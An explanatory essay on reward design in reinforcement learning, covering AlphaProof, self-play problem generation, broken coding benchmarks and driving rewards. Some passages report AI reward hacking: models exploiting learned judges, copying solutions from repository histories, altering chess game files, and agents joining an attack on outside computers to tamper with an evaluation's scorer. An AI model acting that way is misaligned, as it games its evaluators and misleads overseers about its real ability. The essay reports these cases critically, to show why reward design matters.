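DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof avoids this difficulty by writing its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero.

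In AlphaProof, a position is a list of what the program may assume and what it still has to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof by one logical step. Lean carries out the tactic and returns the new position, so AlphaProof can search ahead as AlphaZero does in chess. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not search this way. AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights and, like AlphaZero's, suggests moves and estimates the value of a position. It began with far more human knowledge than AlphaZero's, because it first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then on 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.

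AlphaProof's reward is −1 for every tactic it applies, so a 12-step proof gets −12. An attempt ends only when the program finds a proof or runs out of time, so it can't improve its reward by giving up. Unlike a win-loss-only reward, this reward favours short proofs, and it addresses the lack of urgency that Samuel and later Schmidt and colleagues had found in their programs. If a proof splits into several parts, only the longest one counts, so parts of five and nine steps give a return of −9 instead of −14.

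Self-play in chess can reach every position from the starting one, but mathematics has no such starting position, so Hubert and colleagues had to supply AlphaProof with problems. They used a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean, which produced around 80 million formal statements. Some translations did not match the original problem, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. It chose between the two at random, so it could also learn from false statements, which it would always have failed to prove.

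The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days. After the main training, AlphaProof kept learning while it tried to solve the hardest problems, by generating variants of a problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and training on them. This solved another 15% of past olympiad and university competition problems beyond those solved by a search of 12 TPU-hours per problem, though it could take hundreds of TPU-days per problem.

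At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, but the programs took up to three days on some problems, and people translated the problems into Lean by hand, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

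That translation matters because Lean can verify only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Lean's natural numbers include zero, for example, so a careless translation of a problem about positive integers could turn a true statement into a false one. Such a mistake does little harm in training, but in a competition the program would be solving the wrong problem.

### When every attempt fails

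AlphaZero always had an opponent about as strong as itself. Leaving draws aside, each side wins about half the games, and the chance that eight games include both a win and a loss for a given side is

1 − 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 99.2%.

The difficulty of a mathematics problem does not adjust to the model's ability. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7%. The other 92.3% of the time, all eight answers are wrong and receive the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

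| Chance of success per attempt | Both outcomes in 8 attempts | Both outcomes in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | 99.997% |
| 15.6% | 74.3% | 93.4% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The second row uses DeepSeek-R1-Zero's initial score on AIME. The model's training questions varied in difficulty, so the actual figures would have varied too, but a model that starts at this level will usually have something to learn from 16 attempts. With a success rate of 1%, a model would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

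Questions that are too easy cause the same problem. If the model answers correctly 99% of the time, all eight answers will be correct in 92.3% of cases. A fixed set of questions therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, whereas a self-play opponent improves along with the learner.

Self-play has a larger advantage than this calculation shows. A single decisive game gives the program examples of both winning and losing play, and AlphaZero also learns from its search, whatever the result.

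Developers can add harder questions as a model improves, but they need a way to check the answers. *CPMobius* points out that checkable questions become more expensive to produce as models overtake human experts in specialised subjects.

### Models that set their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model both sets the problems and solves them. It first writes a short program and an input. A computer runs the program, checks that it is safe and always gives the same output, and records the result. The model then tries to solve problems based on that record.

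Suppose a program doubles a number and adds 3, so an input of 4 gives an output of 11. The model may have to predict the output from the program and the input, or find an input that produces 11. In a third kind of problem, it receives several pairs of inputs and outputs and writes the program. Nobody has to supply the questions or the answers, although the model has already learned from a large amount of human text.

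The proposer needs a reward of its own, or it could keep setting trivial or impossible problems. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common choice. If the solver succeeds in a proportion s of its attempts, the proposer receives 1 − s, or nothing if s is 0 or 1. With eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right once and 0.5 for one that it gets right four times.

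This reward does not aim for a success rate of one half. If the solver has a probability p of succeeding on each of eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is

1 − p − (1 − p)⁸.

The proposer's average reward is highest, at about 0.65, when the solver's chance of success, p, is 0.26. It falls to 0.50 when p is 0.5 and to 0.07 when p is 0.01. A proposer that maximised this reward would therefore set problems that the solver fails about three times in four. Eight attempts at such a problem include both a success and a failure 91% of the time, so the solver would usually have something to learn from.

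But a difficult problem may not be useful. A proposer could earn this reward with long, tedious arithmetic that the solver sometimes gets right, even if practising it does not improve the solver's reasoning. Chess programs don't face this risk in the same way, because an opponent can make the game harder only by playing better chess, which is the skill both sides are meant to learn. Some developers reduce the risk by having a judge score the problems. *CompassPlay* changes the reward to depend on how a problem changes the solver as well as on how hard the problem is.

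*SPIRAL* (2025) reintroduces an opponent by training language models through self-play in zero-sum games. A model playing against itself will again win about half its games. Its developers want it to reason better in general, so the approach depends on how much of what it learns from games carries over to other tasks.

More recent work tries to extend self-play and make it more reliable. *CPMobius* trains a coach and a player together, and warns that methods without human data can collapse or become repetitive. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to long tasks whose rewards divide into parts that a program can check. *G-Zero* (2026) attempts self-play for open-ended writing, which has no definite right answer. It also discusses methods that take the reward from a model's own probabilities or internal activity. These methods carry a risk similar to that of Samuel's checkers program, which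 could make its scores agree with one another without playing any better.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

A program that checks computer code can mark a correct solution as wrong, an error the rules of chess never make when scoring a checkmate. OpenAI found many such errors in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had widely used to measure progress. Each problem comes from a bug already fixed in an open-source project. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and its solution must pass tests it cannot see.

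OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). OpenAI had selected problems that o3 often failed, so this percentage does not apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark, but 82 faulty problems would be at least 16% of the total.

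In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests required a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentioned that name, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 26 problems, the tests covered features that the description left out. One set of tests came from a repair of three faults in a mathematical function, but the description mentioned only one.

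These faults also gave an advantage to models that had seen the original fix in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company's auditors had considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning included details from the project's release notes about when the parameter was added. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro.

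Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated review supervised by researchers identified 200, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. Many had the same faults as before, but the engineers also reported that 9.4% of all the problems had tests that an incomplete solution could pass.

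The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through a solution that happened to match the tests, an incomplete solution, or knowledge of the original repair.

OpenAI audited these problems as tests of finished models, but developers also train models on similar problems. DeepSeek's training data included about 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from real projects, each with unit tests that determined the reward. If such tests are too strict, a model can write 16 correct solutions and learn nothing because all of them fail. If one passes because it happens to use the expected name, training makes that name more likely, even though the solution is no better than the others. Tests that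 are too lenient reward the model for incomplete work.

Before training begins, developers can check whether their tests reject correct programs or accept incorrect ones. To prepare code examples for DeepSeek-R1, the researchers had another model write test cases for several thousand competition problems. They discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, then chose tests that known incorrect solutions failed. This works well for competition problems, which have many past solutions to compare, but a repair to a large project may have only one.

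Answer checkers can also accept wrong reasoning in mathematics and science. DeepSeek used 22,000 science questions with four to eight possible answers, so a random guess would earn the reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time. Random guesses tend to average out over many questions, like lucky wins in backgammon, but the reward reinforces a mistaken method that reliably leads to the correct option.

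### Keeping the reward out of reach

Sutton and Barto assume that a learner cannot change how its reward is computed, so it can earn more only by doing better at the task as the reward defines it. Board games meet this condition because a program can choose only among legal moves, and no legal move changes the definition of checkmate. The designer can then follow the maxim and leave the method of winning to the program.

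DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mathematics training was nearly as secure. The model could only write text, and a separate program compared its answer with a stored solution. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use a neural network to judge the answers, because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training. They did use one to reward helpfulness in DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, that reward kept rising while the model's programming score fell, because the model had learned to produce answers that the judge scored too highly, without altering the judge itself. The researchers therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

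Software tasks give a model more ways to score well without doing the work, because it often has to run commands and edit files. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. If a model can also edit the files that determine its score, it may be able to change the result directly. A reward based only on the final score gives the same credit for tampering as for a real solution.

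In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some language models, when told to beat a strong chess engine, altered the game files instead of winning by legal moves. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported on AI agents that had joined an attack on outside computers during an evaluation. They found that the agents most often joined to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

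## Why driving has no win-loss reward

Chess players agree on what counts as a win, and tournament rules set the value of a draw, but no equivalent rulebook exists for scoring a car journey. A designer who adapted the chess reward to driving, with +1 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −1 for a crash, would have to decide which outcomes earn which values.

### The price of a crash

If a trip ends in a crash with probability q and otherwise ends in arrival, the average reward for setting out is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. This is positive whenever q is below one half, so the program would set out on a trip with a 49% chance of crashing. The same arithmetic is right for chess, because a player should give up a certain draw for a 51% chance of winning and a 49% chance of losing.

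If the program earns 1 for arriving and loses C for a crash, which happens with probability q, its average reward for a trip is (1 − q) − qC. This equals the reward of 0 for staying parked when C = (1 − q)/q. For the program to refuse every trip with a crash risk above one in a million, C has to be at least 999,999, or about a million times the reward for arriving.

The designer has to choose such ratios for driving, whereas the rules of chess supply them. One option is to match the risk that people accept. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) cites US government data for 2021 that give one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. If each trip is 10 km, that is one crash in 82,900 trips, which would give a penalty of about 83,000. The paper also cites a rate of one crash per 24,800 km for San Francisco, which would give a penalty of about 2,500.

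The designer also has to decide how much more reward to give for a longer trip. With a penalty of 83,000 and a reward of 1 for any arrival, a car exactly as safe as the average driver would make a 10 km trip but not a 100 km one, because the longer trip has ten times the risk.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death was worth $11.60. If arriving is worth $11.60 to a passenger, a penalty a million times that size is about right for a crash that kills one person but far too high for a scraped bumper.

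A reward based only on arrival and crashes would also let the car drive to its destination at walking pace, break traffic laws and throw its passengers about. Knox and colleagues list eight things that a reward for driving might have to measure, including time, legality, fuel, wear, passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. These have different units. Breaking the law, for instance, can lead to a fine or to time in court or prison.

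Even progress towards the destination is hard to score. Knox and colleagues would much rather use a taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start than one that always stops halfway, but both earn the same if the reward is proportional to the distance covered.

### Faults in published rewards

Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They studied ten in detail, usually with help from the authors, and developed eight checks for a reward. Failing any of the first four checks indicates a fault, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

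| Problem to check for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Rewards for a method of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 publications, and arguably 2 more |
| A worse drive scores higher than a better one | 7 of the 9 rewards they could calculate |
| The reward accepts more risk than people would | All 9 |
| The program learns to exploit a loophole | One mild case, in a racing game |
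| The reward omits an outcome that matters | No count |
| The reward counts the same outcome twice | No count |
| Designers adjust the reward until the trained car drives well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| The publication does not fully specify the task | 9 of 10 |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher score. Designers can easily create such a reward by accident. Suppose a car earns a total of 1 for progress, spread evenly along the route, and loses 0.3 for a crash. Crashing halfway then earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, more than the 0 for staying parked.

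The third check reverses the crash-penalty calculation to find the crash rate at which a reward makes driving no better than staying parked. With the chess reward and 10 km trips, that rate is one crash every two trips, or one every 15 km if the crashes happen halfway through a trip. Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with their rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those teenagers and still score at least as well as a parked car. One of the nine rewards was for the racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

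A low crash penalty might help a program learn, because an untrained program crashes so often that, with a penalty of a million, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a program that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the designer has to specify the true reward separately. Of the ten publications Knox and colleagues studied in detail, eight rewarded a method of driving, and none of the eight separated those rewards from the true one.

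### Is smooth driving a goal or a method?

The publications rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, not changing lanes and steering straight. Knox and colleagues see these as methods of driving well, and think rewarding them violates Sutton and Barto's maxim. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the cars kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line, as the researchers who trained them acknowledged.

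Lane-keeping can itself be part of the goal of driving, because other drivers rely on a car's position to predict where it will go, and traffic law restricts where it may drive. Smoothness is more clearly part of the goal, because passengers feel sharp turns and sudden stops. A trip that makes them sick has gone badly even if the car arrives safely and on time.

One way to tell whether a feature of driving is a goal or just a method is to ask whether anyone would give up something else they want for it. Many passengers would accept a slightly longer journey for a smoother ride, so smoothness is part of what they want. Hardly anyone would accept a longer journey to be ten centimetres nearer the centre of the lane. Staying centred is therefore mostly a method, although staying out of the oncoming lane is a matter of law and safety. Much of the reason to reward smoothness also disappears when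 the car has no passengers.

### Learning from rare crashes

Even with the right penalty, a program would learn very slowly from real trips. At a rate of one crash in 82,900 trips, the result of a trip carries about 0.0002 bits, so a program would need about 4,700 trips to get as much information as it gets from one decisive game between equal players. A designer would need about three million trips without a crash to show with 95% confidence that the risk of a crash on each trip is below one in a million.

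AlphaZero could lose millions of games in training without harming anyone, but a car cannot learn by crashing on public roads. Tesauro warned of this kind of difficulty in 1995, when he considered using TD-Gammon's method for robots and financial trading. He wrote that outside games, designers may no longer be able to simulate the whole environment. A robot may have to learn what its motor commands do, whereas a game program picks its next position from a list of legal ones. A trading program may have only a fixed amount of market history to learn from, instead of the almost unlimited experience a game program can generate. Tesauro recommended starting with problems that designers can simulate, such as planning a robot's path.

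Developers of driving programs have followed this route, but a program can learn only from what its simulator includes. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that the simulated cars at first took sharp bends at speeds impossible on a real road. The researchers had to add a limit on tyre grip and vary how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration. Without this variation, the programs made no meaningful progress when moved to CARLA, a more realistic simulator.

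### 1.6 billion simulated kilometres

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple provide the strongest evidence that self-play can work for driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. One neural network design controlled all of them, with about three million weights for choosing actions and as many for estimating value. Training used no examples from human drivers. In under ten days on eight graphics processors, the simulated road users covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. This cost under $8,000, based on the researchers' estimate of less than $5 per million km.

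The simulator made dangerous situations easy to practise. Up to 5% of the drivers sometimes could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random. As training went on, most of the experience became routine, so the program discarded about 80% of it and learned from moments when an action turned out better or worse than expected.

The researchers call their reward minimalistic, but it has about ten terms. These are the main ones.

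| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Collision | Between 0 and −3, and a further −0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Leaving the road | Between 0 and −3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | Between 0 and −1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit | Between 0 and −0.1 per time step |
| Moving forwards along the lane | Up to +0.0025 per second |

Smaller reward terms cover lane position, reversing and time. Each road user received random weights within set ranges, and the network received its own weights as input but not those of others. It therefore learned many styles of driving and how to cope with reckless drivers nearby. To make it drive cautiously, the researchers could set the safety weights high.

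Even the most cautious setting gives a crash only a small penalty. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the penalty is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, so a trip with a single goal would be worth starting at a crash risk of up to 1/5.5, or 18%. Yet in a long simulation with cautious settings, the cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. This is probably because the penalty matters only when safety conflicts with another reward, and a skilled driver can usually avoid a collision by taking a second or two longer.

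Because the program discounted later rewards, waiting at a long red light could reduce its total reward by more than the penalty for driving through. The researchers kept the reward the same and limited red lights in training to ten seconds. In tests, the program still waited at much longer ones.

### What the benchmarks measured

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the same network on three benchmarks without further training. CARLA has long routes with staged hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes based on recorded traffic.

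| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The researchers created their own formula for the Waymax score because the benchmark has no overall score. The program had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the researchers judged five of them to be both avoidable and the program's fault. The scenes came from real traffic, but simple rules controlled the other cars, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to the program.

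The benchmarks also define good driving differently. In CARLA, running a red light lowers the score nearly as much as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan has no penalty for running a red light, and stopping hard for one can lower the score. Gigaflow did well on both, so its success is less likely to have depended on one particular definition, but a developer would still have to choose one before putting the car on the road.

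The 3 million km figure is not directly comparable with the 829,000 km that people drive per police-reported crash. It is stricter in one respect, because it includes every collision and every departure from the road. But all the simulated drivers were cautious copies of the same network, and they received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of detecting them with cameras. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they cannot make claims about real roads until researchers have transferred such a program from simulation to reality and modelled its sensors much more closely.

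Later projects have begun to address these limits. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a network on simulated camera views, but uses an imitation method instead of reinforcement learning. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and gave all road users the same dynamics. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists different dynamics, goals and rewards.

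### Traffic rules that self-play did not learn

Sisask and colleagues tried a similar method on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use their program. Their two networks scored between 17 and 30 on the CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. The networks had about a tenth as many weights as Gigaflow's and trained on at most 630 years of simulated experience, so the gap does not show that the method fails, and the networks' particular mistakes are more informative.

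The researchers reviewed 110 cases in which one of the networks broke CARLA's red-light rule. About 84% seem to have occurred because training and CARLA defined a violation differently. In training, a car lost reward if it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. In the other 16%, the car drove around the end of the stop line through the oncoming lane, where the reward had no penalty for passing a red light.

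The reward had no term for giving way at a junction, and the cars learned to avoid each other without learning the give-way rule. In 63 tests, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. They never collided, but in 59% of the tests the car on the main road gave way to the other. When the researchers hid the lines, the behaviour changed in only one test.

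Adding a reward for giving way is difficult. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general method for calculating whether a car gave way, because a car can do so by slowing down well before the line and never stopping. They suggest combining self-play with examples from human drivers.

As in Diplomacy, copies of one program can settle on a convention that nobody else follows. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It uses a model of human driving to reward the program for behaving more like a human driver.

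*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines a simple reward for reaching a goal safely with a penalty for departing from human examples, much as Diplodocus did. The method needed only 30 minutes of recorded driving, 2,500 times less than comparable imitation methods, and 15 hours of training on one consumer graphics processor. The trained program coordinated with recorded human drivers it had not seen in training. But recorded drivers cannot react to the program, so this test does not show what would happen if the program and a human driver each tried to anticipate the other.
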